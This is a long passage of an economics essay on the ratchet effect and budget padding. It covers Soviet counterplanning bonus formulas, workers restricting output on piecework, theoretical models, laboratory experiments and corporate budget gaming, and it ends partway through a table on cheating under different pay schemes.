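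The formula is less useful to a planner who only wants as many units as possible. In a year when ordinary effort yields 106, the plant stops at 120, whereas under a piece rate it would have made 126. Average output over the five years is the same under both schemes, but the formula concentrates the extra work in the bad years, when each unit is hardest to make. The planner also loses output whenever the plant declares too little. With ordinary output of 100, a plant that cautiously declares 110 stops at 114, because the next unit would cost it more than 0.7. Had it declared 120, it would have made 120.

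A plant can steer its results without changing its effort if it can move output from one year to another. A surplus unit earns 0.7 this year, but it earns 1 if the plant hides it in the warehouse and includes it in next year's declaration. A plant that is one unit short can borrow one from next year, which saves 1.3 now and costs 1 later. The tank factory in Cheliabinsk had borrowed this way to secure its monthly bonus, and the new formula still gave managers a reason to do so.

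### Where the theory broke down

Weitzman assumed that an enterprise's supplies were fixed, whatever it declared. But planners wanted the declarations partly to decide how to divide supplies among enterprises. Several economists showed that honesty is no longer an enterprise's best strategy when its declaration affects its supplies. In Wang's summary of work by Loeb and Magat, each enterprise can gain by exaggerating even if all the others tell the truth, and the economy is worse off as a result.

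Suppose an honest plant gets enough steel to make 120, declares 120 and earns 70. Another plant with the same equipment claims that it could make 140 with more steel. The planner believes it and sends the steel, but the plant makes only 132. It pays a penalty of 10.4 for missing its target by 8, but its planned bonus was 90, so it still takes home 79.6. It gains more from the extra steel than it loses by lying. Some other plant goes without that steel and might have made better use of it.

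This matters a great deal for the Soviet case because the state rationed most supplies, and a plant asking for free steel had no financial reason to ask for less. The problem can be milder if the enterprise has to pay for what it uses. Hildebrandt extended Weitzman's model to an enterprise that chooses how much to spend on production and bears a share of the cost. In a simplified version, the enterprise spends until the last ruble brings in just enough extra planned bonus to cover its share of that ruble, then chooses its target by much the same rule as in the original model.

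Paying for the bonuses was another difficulty. Weitzman noted that when effort matters, the coefficients should equal the full value of the output. If an extra promised unit is worth 1 ruble to the economy, the enterprise should get the whole ruble, or it will stop working too soon. A planner who minds the expense could try to recover the money by lowering the tentative bonus, but would need to know how much the enterprise can really make to judge how far to lower it. In *Limitations on the Use of Information Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, Miller and Murrell found more generally that once managers' effort matters, or the planner counts bonuses as a cost, there may be no scheme that brings both honest reports and the best result for the planner.

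Planners may also care how the bonuses are distributed. An efficient plant with good machines can honestly declare a high target and collect a large bonus, while a plant with old machines gets little. Miller and Murrell later found, in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, that only one bonus function leads to an efficient outcome, and that it also fixes the distribution of managers' incomes. If planners include a different distribution in their aims, no optimal bonus function exists. Weitzman had noted that Soviet authorities sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to reduce the differences between enterprises' bonus funds. He warned that doing this systematically would defeat the purpose of the incentives, since a plant that expects officials to trim a large bonus has little reason to aim for one.

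The formula also required a single performance measure. Weitzman analysed one indicator and assumed a fixed mix of products, but the Soviet authorities were then using three indicators: output value, profit rate and labour productivity. A factory could still declare an honest target for its ruble output and then meet it by making heavy, expensive goods that nobody needed.

### What happened in the factories

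The best direct evidence about the targets is a 1979 observation by the economist Conn, reported by Wang, that Soviet managers by and large kept the planners' tentative target as their own. If so, the planners learned very little from the second stage of the scheme, because they mostly got back the figure they had sent out.

Conn offered several explanations. Managers may have feared that lowering the target would harm their careers, while the risk and extra work discouraged them from raising it. The planners might also have set the tentative target high to prevent managers from earning large bonuses by raising it.

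The career explanation fits the formula well. The published γ covered only the money an enterprise lost from its bonus fund, but a manager who missed the plan could also expect a reprimand or a transfer. Suppose a shortfall of one unit felt to the manager like a loss of 5 instead of 1.3. By Weitzman's rule, the manager would then declare a figure that the plant had a 93 percent chance of meeting. The planners would receive something close to a guaranteed minimum instead of the median that the formula was meant to elicit.

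The procedure also caused administrative trouble. Weitzman found scattered reports of enterprises that struggled to understand or apply it. Soviet press reports suggested that even the planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it after unforeseen events. In February 1977, six years after the reform began, *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta* was still printing rules on how enterprises should draw up counterplans and the rewards for fulfilling them.

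Planners evidently didn't come to trust the targets enterprises declared. Throughout the 1970s the search continued for a formula to measure how demanding a plan was, and in 1980 Gosplan adopted official instructions for the calculation. There would have been little need for such a measure if the bonus formula had revealed what enterprises could make.

### The formula, the planners or the supplies

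The new rules were supposed to weaken the ratchet effect. In principle, the planners set the tentative targets and coefficients for every year at the start of the five-year plan and then didn't change them. A plant that did unusually well in the second year would keep the benefit until the next five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem considerably less acute, although he didn't yet know whether the planners were keeping to the rule. The instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations.

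A plant had good reason to doubt that the formula's numbers would last. In 1973 the government made labour productivity targets obligatory. In 1979 it replaced gross output per worker with net output per worker and changed how the bonus fund was calculated. Hewett (1984) describes new reforms every five or six years, roughly in step with the five-year plans, and cites the economist Gertrude Schroeder's phrase "treadmill of reforms". In yearly planning, too, a plant could end up with a target quite different from the one in its draft.

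Grigoriadis, in university lecture slides, blames the failure of counterplanning on the ratchet, because planners could not credibly promise to leave the next target alone. In theory, the ratchet could reduce output even if managers forecast honestly. Wang reports a two-period model by Snowberger in which the tentative target rises after a good year, so the manager decides to make less and declares that lower output accurately. A planner comparing declarations with deliveries would see accurate forecasts and might think the scheme was working.

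According to Wang, Holmstrom (1982) argued in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* that the ratchet could even play a positive role if planners adjusted the coefficients appropriately. But planners would have to announce how they would revise the figures and then keep to it, and Soviet planners had trouble keeping to much simpler rules.

Supply shortages must have made matters worse. When a manager didn't know whether the steel would arrive, output could vary widely, and a cautious declaration could be far below what the plant would make in a normal year. A high declaration also did little good unless the planners sent the supplies to meet it. But shortages alone would not explain what Conn saw. Enterprises could choose a target below the tentative one, and a plant that expected to run out of steel would have gained by doing so, because the formula cut the bonus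 more for missing a promised unit than for not promising it. Managers seldom did this, which suggests they doubted that they could lower a target without the state holding it against them.

The main fault was probably in the planners' commitments. The formula also had a weakness where declarations affected supplies, but that weakness encourages enterprises to promise too much, and Soviet enterprises were mostly promising too little. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, consisting mainly of economists' observations and changes in the official rules, with no comparison of forecasts and results before and after 1971. The scheme also operated alongside chronic shortages, harsh treatment of failure and frequent changes of indicator, so it is hard to separate their effects.

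Weitzman and Hildebrandt both saw possible uses for the idea in the United States, where companies later adopted versions of it for their sales forces. Weitzman suggested using it when the government pays a firm to build something new, such as an experimental nuclear reactor, and needs an honest cost estimate early on. Hildebrandt noted that American agencies already used performance incentives, including in moon programme contracts worth several billion dollars, but that these paid only for the result. He proposed paying for the choice of target too. He also noted that an American contractor and the government agreed on the terms in a contract, whereas the Soviet state had set the targets and rewards by itself and expected managers to comply, a difference that bears on the problem of commitment.

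## Holding back output so that the next target stays low

Like Soviet directors, many American factory workers in the 1930s and 1940s feared that a good result would bring a harder target. They were on *piecework*, which pays a set price for each finished piece. If they earned too much on a job, they expected the company to time it again and cut the price. They would then have to make more pieces for the same wage, just as they would under a higher target. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942) traces much of workers' hostility to incentive pay back to cuts they had experienced.

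### The ceiling on the shop floor

Workers without a union also held back output, as Mathewson described in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (1931). The sociologist Donald Roy later saw this himself while working as a machinist in a steel processing mill for 11 months in the mid-1940s, during his doctoral studies. He reported in a 1952 article that the men restricted production every day, and that sticking to the "bogey", the shop's informal ceiling, was only one of several ways they did it.

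*Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) reviews what Roy saw. On "gravy jobs", where the price was generous, the machinists earned up to the ceiling and then slowed down or left their machines. Some men on the night shift worked less than half their hours. When the price was poor, they also worked slowly, hoping that management would time the job again and raise the price. Both habits reduced their immediate earnings but protected the price they would get later.

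Other workers finished the pieces but chose when to report them to management. In the 1950s Tom Lupton studied a garment maker and an electrical components firm in Britain, and at one of them he found workers keeping completed pieces in a "kitty". They reported these pieces on days when they had made less, which kept their recorded output and pay level.

The union at the Wisconsin Motor Corporation openly ran a ceiling on the pay its members could draw. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scofield v. NLRB*, the ceiling began in 1938 as a gentlemen's agreement, and from 1944 the union could fine or expel members who broke it. Members could produce as much as they liked, but the company held back any pay above the ceiling and paid it out for days when, for example, a machine broke down. Since the company kept the account of this pay, the ceiling hid nothing from it and looks more like bargaining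 over the pace of work than concealment.

Workers also enforced the informal ceilings on each other. Roy's colleagues told him how much he could earn as soon as he arrived, and put pressure on anyone who went over it. In Tom Lupton's factory, a man who worked too fast was called a "job-spoiler". The pressure makes sense if the price of a job applies to everybody who does it, because one fast worker can then cost all the others money.

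Fear of a price cut explains only some of what Roy saw. The machinists sometimes slowed down when they could safely have earned more, and sometimes worked fast for no financial reason, treating the quota as a game. Someone watching only their output could not have told these motives apart.

### How much of the bonus a worker keeps

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, put the problem into a model with a definite rule for raising targets. In a simple version, the worker earns 1 for every unit above the target and loses 1 for every unit below it. Next year's target then moves part of the way towards this year's output:

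next target = this target + λ × (output − this target)

Lambda (λ) is the share of the surplus that the principal adds to the next target. If λ is 0.3, a worker who beats a target of 100 by 10 units faces a target of 103 next year.

Suppose the worker makes one extra unit this year and changes nothing afterwards. The unit earns 1 now. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the worker λ. In the year after that, some of the increase has worn off, because output is now falling short of the raised target and the target moves back towards it. The remaining increase is λ(1 − λ), then λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Money that the worker will lose later matters less than money now, so each loss has to be discounted at a yearly rate *r*:

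later losses = λ/(1 + *r*) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + *r*)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Each term is (1 − λ)/(1 + *r*) times the one before it, so the series adds up to λ/(*r* + λ). The worker keeps what is left of the original 1:

share kept = 1 − λ/(*r* + λ) = *r*/(*r* + λ)

With λ at 0.3 and *r* at 0.1, the worker keeps 0.1/0.4, or one quarter.

| Year | Rise in the target caused by one extra unit | Value to the worker today |
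|---|---|---|
| This year | none | +1.00 |
| 1 year later | 0.300 | −0.27 |
| 2 years later | 0.210 | −0.17 |
| 3 years later | 0.147 | −0.11 |
| 4 years later | 0.103 | −0.07 |
| All later years together | 0.240 | −0.12 |
| Total | 1.000 | about +0.25 |

The rises in the target add up to one full unit, so the principal eventually takes back the whole bonus, and the worker gains only by having the money earlier. Even a slow ratchet can therefore do a lot of damage. If λ is only 0.1, a worker whose discount rate is also 0.1 keeps half the bonus's value. A very patient worker keeps almost none of it at any λ above zero.

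In the earlier example, each extra unit had an effort cost 0.05 higher than the one before, and the plant made 20 units under a plain piece rate of 1. With the ratchet, an extra unit is worth only 0.25 to the plant, so it makes 5.

The principal could restore the incentive by paying a bonus of 4 per unit, of which the worker would keep 1. But this would also make the worker's pay this year depend more on luck. A worker who loses one unit to a broken machine would lose 4 this year and get back 3, in today's money, through easier targets later. A worker who needs the money this year, to pay rent for example, might not want that arrangement.

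The calculation assumes that the worker never leaves and knows λ. A worker who might leave has less to fear from future targets. One who doesn't know λ has to guess how the principal will use the information.

### Paying for the truth without a promise

Weitzman's principal follows a fixed rule, but real planners mostly decide next year's terms when next year comes. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; published as an article in 1985) models this case with two periods and two types of plant, efficient and inefficient. The planner sees output but not the plant's type or costs.

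For example, suppose each unit is worth 1 to the planner, who pays the plant 1 per unit minus a fixed deduction. An efficient plant does best to make 20 units, at an effort cost of 10, while an inefficient plant does best to make 10 units, at an effort cost of 5. A planner who could tell them apart would deduct 10 from the efficient plant's pay and 5 from the inefficient plant's, leaving each just willing to operate.

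The efficient plant can pass for an inefficient one by making 10 units in the first year. With its better equipment, these take only 2.5 in effort, so before the deduction it clears 7.5 instead of 10. In the second year the planner takes it for an inefficient plant and deducts only 5. The plant now makes 20 units and clears 20 − 10 − 5 = 5. If it had been honest in the first year, the planner would have deducted 10 and the plant would have cleared nothing. Ignoring discounting, the plant hides its efficiency because it gives up 2.5 in the first year to gain 5 in the second.

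The planner can get the truth by raising the first-year bonus until hiding output costs the plant too much. In this example, effort costs rise with the square of output, and the loss from hiding rises with the square of the first-year bonus. The bonus has to reach about 1.41 before hiding costs the plant 5. The planner then pays 1.41 for units that are worth 1, only because the plant can't trust the planner not to change next year's terms.

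Freixas and colleagues found that the best first-year bonus is normally at least as high as it would be in a one-year relationship. Sometimes the planner does better to let efficient plants hide their efficiency, especially when the two types are much alike and there is little to learn. The planner can also offer first-year terms so poor that inefficient plants shut down. An efficient plant could then hide only by producing nothing, which is a much larger sacrifice. So planners may close plants they would have kept open in a one-year relationship.

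A planner who could make a binding promise would never do worse by making one, because they could promise to do exactly what they would have done anyway. Yet planners seldom bind themselves. Freixas and colleagues suggest that a planner may be replaced by somebody who feels no duty to keep the promise, that detailed plans for many years and many plants are expensive to write, and that new information may arrive. Laffont and Tirole (1988) similarly argue that in organisations generally, contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to foresee, so somebody inside the organisation has to have discretion, and can use it against those who have revealed what they can do.

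A worker can have a reason to hold back output even without knowing anything the firm doesn't. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* considers a firm that installs new equipment when neither side yet knows how much work is reasonable. Adjusting the standard as results come in is sensible, but the prospect of that adjustment weakens the incentive to work hard while everyone is learning.

### Experiments on holding back

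Outsiders usually can't see how much workers could have produced, so it is hard to prove that workers held back output. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, found only four earlier experiments that tested directly for this behavior. Three were two-period laboratory games in which participants with high or low ability chose an output figure without doing actual work.

The first experiment, by Chaudhuri in 1998, found little sign of a ratchet effect. Most participants playing workers revealed in the first period whether they were productive. But those playing the principal rarely raised the quota afterwards, so the workers had little reason to hide their productivity.

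In 1999 Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu ran an experiment in which both students and managers of Chinese firms played the parts of firms and planners. Productive firms tended to produce less in the first period than would have earned them the most in a single period, to avoid a more demanding target in the second. Including managers matters because students might hold back, or fail to, only because the situation is unfamiliar. In the experiment in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), the worker chose high or low output and the firm then chose how much rent to charge. Many able workers chose low output to avoid the higher rent.

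At Texas Tech University, Cardella and Depew had participants do real work, a simple task paid at a piece rate, over two periods. One group had a fixed rate throughout, which showed how much people could produce when they had no reason to hold back. Others knew that their rate would fall in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they produced significantly less in the first period than the fixed-rate group.

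Workers who had held back their output were also less productive later, an effect the theory leaves out, probably because they had missed practice. A principal who eventually persuades such workers to do their best may therefore get less from them than if they had never held back.

In the fourth earlier experiment, at a tree-planting firm, Bellemare and Shearer told planters that they might get a higher piece rate if their output in a trial period was low enough. The planters planted less than in a control period. This is the strongest of these tests in one respect, because the planters were doing their own jobs for their usual employer. It is also rather crude, because the firm openly offered a reward for low output, whereas most workers have to guess how their employer will react.

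### Farms, schools and company managers

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is more mixed. Cardella and Depew describe a 1999 study by Allen and Lueck that found little evidence of a ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers. They think the effect may be unimportant in modern farming, or that the study could not detect it because it assumed that landowners' choice between new and existing tenants was unrelated to the outcome. Macartney (2016) studied teachers who could earn bonuses when their pupils beat a target. Pupils' results matched the pattern we would expect if teachers were holding back to keep later targets low, but he inferred the teachers' effort from those results.

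Studies of company managers often begin by checking whether targets rise after a good year. They do, but this alone doesn't show that managers have reason to hold back. Suppose a manager has a target of 100 and expects to meet it exactly. She makes 120, partly because of improvements that will last, and now expects to make 118 next year. If her superior raises the target to 110, she will still find it easier to reach than the old one.

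Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, therefore used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to examine how difficult managers thought their targets were. Targets rose after good performance, as earlier studies had found, but managers who had done well considered their next targets less difficult. On this evidence, the authors rejected the ratchet effect for high-level managers. They also used a model to show that tests in earlier research could indicate a ratchet effect where there was none.

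The result was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible. One reading is that superiors deliberately leave good managers some slack so that those managers have no reason to hide what they can do. But the surveys measure perceptions, and a manager who has just had a good year may be more confident about any target. They also cover senior people with long relationships to protect, who were in a much stronger position than a machinist whose foreman could re-time the job next week.

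### Promises and how employers get round them

The direct remedy is to promise not to raise the target or cut the rate. Soviet planners tried this in 1971 by fixing the terms for five years, with little success. Workers may be more likely to believe a private employer, because a company that cuts one rate risks losing the trust of all its workers. A union can also make the employer keep its promise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in 1942 that incentive pay prevailed in some plants and industries with well-established union agreements, although other unions had eliminated it or kept it out.

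Even so, an employer can get around such a promise without technically breaking it. According to Cardella and Depew, management can give the job to new workers at a lower rate, move the existing workers to jobs with less generous rates, or put the job in a different category. A promise also needs some exception for new equipment. If a machine doubles what everyone can produce, the old piece rate doubles their pay for the same effort. Once there is an exception, the workers have to trust management not to abuse it.

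Holmstrom's alternative is to promise to revise targets by a rule announced in advance. This promise also depends on trust, because if a planner's successor would ignore a fixed target, the planner could hardly guarantee that the successor would follow a rule.

Employees may also keep working past a target if they trust the person who sets it. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* gives the example of an accounting team that could finish its monthly closing work in 10 hours. The team might well take longer, for fear that 10 hours would become the new standard and leave no margin for unexpected problems. The article reports research by Bol and Lill that points to trust as the remedy. This fits the survey finding about credible commitments, although new principals have to earn that trust over several years.

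### Peers and rival employers

A principal can also base the target on what other workers achieve. If nobody's own output affects their own target, the ratchet gives no individual a reason to hold back. A group average that includes the worker works nearly as well. In the example with λ at 0.3 and *r* at 0.1, a worker who produces an extra unit loses 75 percent of the bonus for it through higher targets. If the principal sets one target for ten people from their average output, the worker loses only a tenth as much and keeps about 92 percent of the bonus.

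Cardella and Depew tested a version of this in which they cut the piece rate in the second period only if a whole group had produced too much in the first. Workers who couldn't talk to one another held back very little, since each could work at full speed and leave the others to hold back. When the researchers let groups talk before starting, the workers held back more.

Talking matters because most of the cost of the extra unit still falls on the other nine workers. They bear 0.675 of it between them, so they have good reason to tell their fast colleague to slow down. Roy's shop was in the same position, with shared prices and plenty of conversation. Comparison with peers should therefore work best when the peers are strangers, perhaps at different sites, but do work similar enough for the comparison to be fair.

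Competition for workers nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in an experiment by Charness and colleagues, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. An able worker who can get a better offer elsewhere has less to fear from showing what they can do, and a firm that exploits the information may lose them. Competition may help less in real labour markets, because rival employers often can't see how productive an individual worker is, and a worker whose skill is in handling one firm's machines may have nowhere better to go.

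### Moving people between jobs

Workers who expect to change jobs soon will not have to meet the targets they leave behind. If the worker in the example has a one in five chance of moving each year, he or she keeps about 56 percent of the bonus instead of 25 percent. A worker who is certain to move at the end of this year keeps all of it.

This remedy rests mainly on theory, and it has drawbacks. Someone about to leave also has no reason not to borrow output from next year, as Soviet managers did from next month. Workers who move can lose the practice that made them productive, a loss that Cardella and Depew found the ratchet itself also causes. And workers may not welcome a move, since employers have used reassignment to cut their rates. Transferring workers weakens the ratchet, but replacing the principal can strengthen it, because the new one may not honour the old one's promises.

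### What past results are good for

All these remedies limit how far the principal can use past results, which are useful information. In a 1991 experiment, Chow, Cooper and Haddad had participants propose budgets for a simple production task and then carry it out. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) reports that participants built in less slack when the researchers set a minimum budget based on past performance, and that this was as effective as truth-inducing pay.

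That counts in favour of ratcheting, but according to Stevens the early budgeting experiments lasted three periods at most, so participants had little time to learn that a poor result now would get them an easier budget later. They also counted one another's output, which may have embarrassed some of them into honesty. A manager who negotiates a budget every year has much longer to learn, and often has a superior who can't count the output so easily.

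## Padding in company budgets

In many companies, managers negotiate their targets for the coming year in an annual budget round. Jensen describes one such round, month by month, at an unnamed company. It ran from May to November.

### One budget round

In mid-May the chief financial officer and the chief strategy officer set the company's target for the following year's net income, or profit after tax, before anyone had asked the divisions what they could earn. They worked backwards from Wall Street analysts' estimates.

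The division heads submitted their forecasts in early June. Each wanted a figure that was easy to reach but not so low that it would infuriate the chief executive. Together the forecasts fell far short of the company's target, and the heads explained why they couldn't do better. In early July the chief executive lost patience and began negotiating with them over who would close the gap. As happened every year, the better negotiators took on a smaller share.

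Suppose two divisions each expect to earn $60 million, and the company wants $110 million from them together. If both forecast $45 million, they fall $20 million short, and splitting that gap evenly gives each a target of $55 million. If one honestly forecasts $60 million and the other still forecasts $45 million, the gap is only $5 million, and the targets become $62.5 million and $47.5 million. The honest division now has to earn $2.5 million more than it expects, while the other has $12.5 million of slack. Under these rules, even a division head who isn't greedy may pad a forecast if they suspect a colleague will. If both had been honest, the forecasts would have totaled $120 million, and the company would have learned that it could aim higher.

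The business units inside each division bargained the same way for the rest of the summer. In many units, as much as 60 percent of expenses came from other departments, so a unit head could often gain more by pushing costs onto a colleague than by raising revenue. By September it was almost impossible to agree on who would pay for shared projects. The company ended up with 14 incompatible e-mail systems, and connecting them later was a substantial part of a $100 million project.

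In September the units presented their plans to senior management and concentrated on the reasons they might miss them. The more convincing a unit was, the more likely management was to lower its plan. Long-term projects were the most useful in bargaining, because they cost money now and brought benefits later. One division had known since the mid-1990s that it had to redesign a product for security reasons before the end of 1999. It repeatedly asked for a lower target so that it could do the work, but top management refused and the work never started. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the new design could have prevented.

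Net income was the only planned figure this company achieved in five years. Other departments also needed reliable revenue and spending figures to plan their own work, so checking the plans against net income alone would have made the company's forecasting look much better than it was.

### Making the result fit

Once managers have an agreed target, they can move sales and costs between years to reach it. Jensen watched this happen at a maker of durable goods whose top managers were struggling to earn their bonuses. In September they announced that prices would rise by 10 percent on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the end of the year. In November, when it was clear they would miss the target anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen thinks they had switched to moving costs into that year. The timing suggests this but doesn't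 prove it, because a company in trouble can also make a large loss honestly.

Jensen thinks the damage is probably small when managers only move profit from one year to another, but it grows when they spend money to do it. The managers who shipped unfinished machines to the Netherlands, for example, earned their bonuses but lowered their company's overall profit.

Some managers go on to commit fraud. The Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech-technology company, recorded 90 percent of its revenue for one quarter of 2000 from 30 deals signed in the last nine days of the quarter. The unit later had to cancel 21 of them. Investigators found that 70 percent of its nearly $160 million in sales over ten months was fictitious. One executive had earned $25 million in bonuses for meeting sales targets before the company fired him.

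Jensen picked these cases to support his argument, and he acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of the total cost. He believes that ending such gaming could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where it occurs. He bases this on Roy's study of a machine shop, which estimated a possible gain of 33 to 150 percent. But the machinists were holding back output on piecework, not proposing budgets, so Roy's estimate is poor evidence about padding.

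### Paying for an honest budget

Researchers have studied padding in laboratories, where they can measure what people are able to produce. The participants, usually students, do a simple task and propose the budget that the researchers will judge them against.

In a 1985 experiment reviewed by Stevens, Young found that people who disliked risk padded their budgets more. He also varied whether superiors knew how much their subordinates could produce, which made no significant difference to padding. But subordinates whose superiors did know reported more social pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure padded less.

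In 1988 Chow, Cooper and Waller compared truth-inducing pay, the idea behind the Soviet formula of 1971, with a scheme that rewarded slack. Truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack when only the subordinates knew how much they could produce, but slack was about the same under both schemes when their superiors knew too. This is encouraging for companies, which need forecasts from managers because the managers know more than their superiors.

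Waller's own experiment of the same year was less encouraging. According to Stevens, switching to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants, who cared about their average pay and not about how much it varied. That fits Weitzman's point about cautious managers under the Soviet scheme. A company using such a formula would get a candid forecast from one manager and a cautious one from another, and might not know which forecast was candid.

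### Why people don't pad as much as they could

Participants in all these experiments padded their budgets less than would have maximized their pay, even when the scheme rewarded slack. Waller's participants set their budgets at an average of 80 percent of their estimated performance, although a budget of zero would have earned them more. They may have been honest, embarrassed or inexperienced.

Stevens tried to separate these explanations with 52 accounting students who translated numbers into letters on a computer. In each round they earned $1.35, plus 5 cents for every unit above the budget they had proposed. A student who could make 20 units would earn $1.60 with a budget of 15 and $2.35 with a budget of zero. Each student played five rounds, enough to learn that lower budgets paid more. Their output was private unless the rules revealed it. In one group the manager, played by the experimenter,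 saw the student's last result and new budget. In another the manager saw only the budget, and in a third the manager saw neither.

The students padded more than those in earlier experiments, but less than they could have. They worried less about their reputation when the manager could see less, but their ethical concerns did not weaken. Students who expressed either concern padded less. They reported these concerns after the experiment, so those who had padded little may have been inclined to credit their own principles. But students who had scored higher on ethical responsibility in a personality questionnaire before the experiment also padded less. If managers behave like these students, fear of looking dishonest will restrain them least where their superiors know least, which is where a company most needs their forecasts.

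Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser (2001) studied padded costs rather than low output targets. *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) describes the set-up. A manager knows what production will cost and asks headquarters for the money. Headquarters knows only the range of possible costs, always pays what the manager asks, and never finds out the true cost. The manager keeps any excess. Someone who cares only about money would always ask for the maximum, but many participants asked for less, giving up income to be at least partly honest.

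This honesty is fairly easy to weaken. In an experiment by Church and colleagues, managers reported less honestly when they shared the gain from padding with an assistant. The researchers suggest that people can excuse a padded budget more easily if it also benefits someone else. In a second experiment, managers who knew that their assistant preferred a truthful report were more honest than those who knew the assistant preferred the money or didn't know what the assistant wanted. A bonus shared by a whole department may therefore encourage padding even if the manager's own share is no larger than before.

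### What an incentive reveals about colleagues

Offering money for honesty may also have a side effect. In *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, Cardinaels and Yin (2013) ran an experiment with 80 students, half acting as superiors and half as subordinates. The subordinates knew their true cost, which averaged about 10 euros. They could report any cost from the true cost up to 20 euros, and they kept the difference. For the first eight rounds they also received a fixed salary of 4 euros.

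The researchers then showed each superior the average reports of four subordinates and paired everyone with a new partner. Each superior could keep the fixed salary or replace it with an incentive of 0.6 times the difference between 20 and the reported cost. The superior received 30 euros minus the reported cost and the subordinate's pay. If the true cost is 10, the two contracts work out as follows.

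| Reported cost | Fixed salary: superior / subordinate | Incentive: superior / subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 16 / 4 | 14 / 6 |
| 15 | 11 / 9 | 12 / 8 |
| 20 (maximum) | 6 / 14 | 10 / 10 |

The incentive reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. A subordinate who reports 20 instead of 10 gains 4 euros under the incentive, compared with 10 under the fixed salary. The incentive is therefore weaker than strictly truth-inducing pay, under which honesty would earn the most. It is better for the superior whenever the reported cost is above about 13.3. The typical subordinate's reports in the first eight rounds had averaged nearly 18, so it isn't surprising that 34 of the 40 superiors chose the incentive.

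Subordinates who received the incentive were more likely to believe that others had reported high costs. Their average agreement was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.5 among those on the fixed salary. Subordinates who believed this also inflated their own reports more. Cardinaels and Yin conclude that subordinates inferred from the superior's choice what the superior had seen, and then followed what they took to be normal behaviour. This offset the direct benefit of the incentive, and overall misreporting did not differ significantly between the two contracts. The effect was strongest among subordinates who had been more honest in the first half.

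Only six subordinates stayed on the fixed salary, so the comparison is fragile. The researchers also asked about beliefs at the end, when people who had inflated their costs had a motive to say that everyone did it. A second experiment with 64 other students partly answers this objection. A coin toss decided the contract, so the contract was not a sign of anyone's past behaviour, and subordinates on both contracts had almost the same beliefs about others. Cardinaels and Yin suggest that companies could leave such decisions to outside consultants, which might make the choice seem less like a judgment of the staff.

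### Jensen's straight line

Jensen would rather remove the reason for padding than pay people to resist it. His bonus depends on performance alone:

bonus = rate × (performance − starting point)

The company sets the bonus rate and the starting point without reference to the manager's budget. A manager whose division earns $60 million gets the same bonus whether the budget was $47.5 million or $62.5 million, so the manager has no financial reason to haggle over it.

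The line relating pay to results also has to be straight, because managers can exploit any bend in it. In January 2001 Chrysler began paying its dealers a bonus that depended on a monthly sales target. A dealer who sold up to 75 percent of the target got nothing. Above that the bonus was $150 per car, rising to $250 at 100 percent of the target and $500 above 110 percent. Suppose the target is 100 cars a month. A dealer who sells 100 in April and 100 in May collects $50,000. If the dealer delays 20 of the April sales until May, the bonus is $12,000 for April and $60,000 for May, or $72,000 for the same 200 cars.

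In April 2001 Chrysler's sales fell 18 percent while the industry's fell 10 percent. Jensen thinks dealers who were going to miss the top rate probably delayed sales until May. One dealer said only that those who were missing their targets had ordered fewer cars, and Chrysler's chief executive blamed difficulty understanding the programme. Chrysler then gave dealers two extra months to make up for a missed target, which made it harder for them to gain by shifting sales.

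Straight-line pay is difficult to maintain. Raising the starting point after a good year brings back the ratchet effect, so Jensen wants companies to fix starting points several years in advance. Superiors also have to accept that some subordinates will earn more than they do. Jensen saw one large technical firm revise its pay to encourage exceptional results and then put the upper limit back. Managers with mortgages also need a lower limit, and any limit puts a bend in the pay line. A "bonus bank" can soften this: the company holds back part of each bonus for a few years and deducts from it when results are bad. Promotions and praise must not depend on meeting the budget either, or managers will still have a reason to negotiate an easy one.

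Straight-line pay does little to stop managers from padding budgets for money they can keep or spend. The managers in the experiment by Evans and colleagues had no bonus target, but they padded their budgets because they could keep the money headquarters gave them. A real manager might spend a padded budget on extra staff, comfort or an easier year. If the manager's bonus depends on profit, wasting the money reduces the bonus, but a manager who gets only a small share of the profit may still prefer to spend the money.

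### Cheating under a target and under a piece rate

Jensen also argues that targets encourage people to lie about their results. Paying a piece rate instead might not help. Someone one unit short of a target can gain a whole bonus with a small lie, but someone on a piece rate gains from every invented unit and has no reason to stop at a particular number. Cadsby, Song and Tapon showed in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* that either scheme could produce more cheating, depending on how guilt grows with the size of the lie.

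They then tested this on 158 students at a Canadian university, who had one minute in each of seven rounds to make words from a set of letters. One group earned 40 cents a word. The second earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, so nine words paid the same under both schemes. The third competed in a tournament that paid $3.60 per round to those at or above the 85th percentile of their session. Another student checked the words, but participants could overrule the checker before reporting their own scores. Participants handed in their workbooks without names, and nobody audited the claims before paying. The researchers had put a different final set of letters in each workbook so they could later match the words to the claims without identifying anyone.

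| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Correct words per person | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Words falsely claimed per person | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
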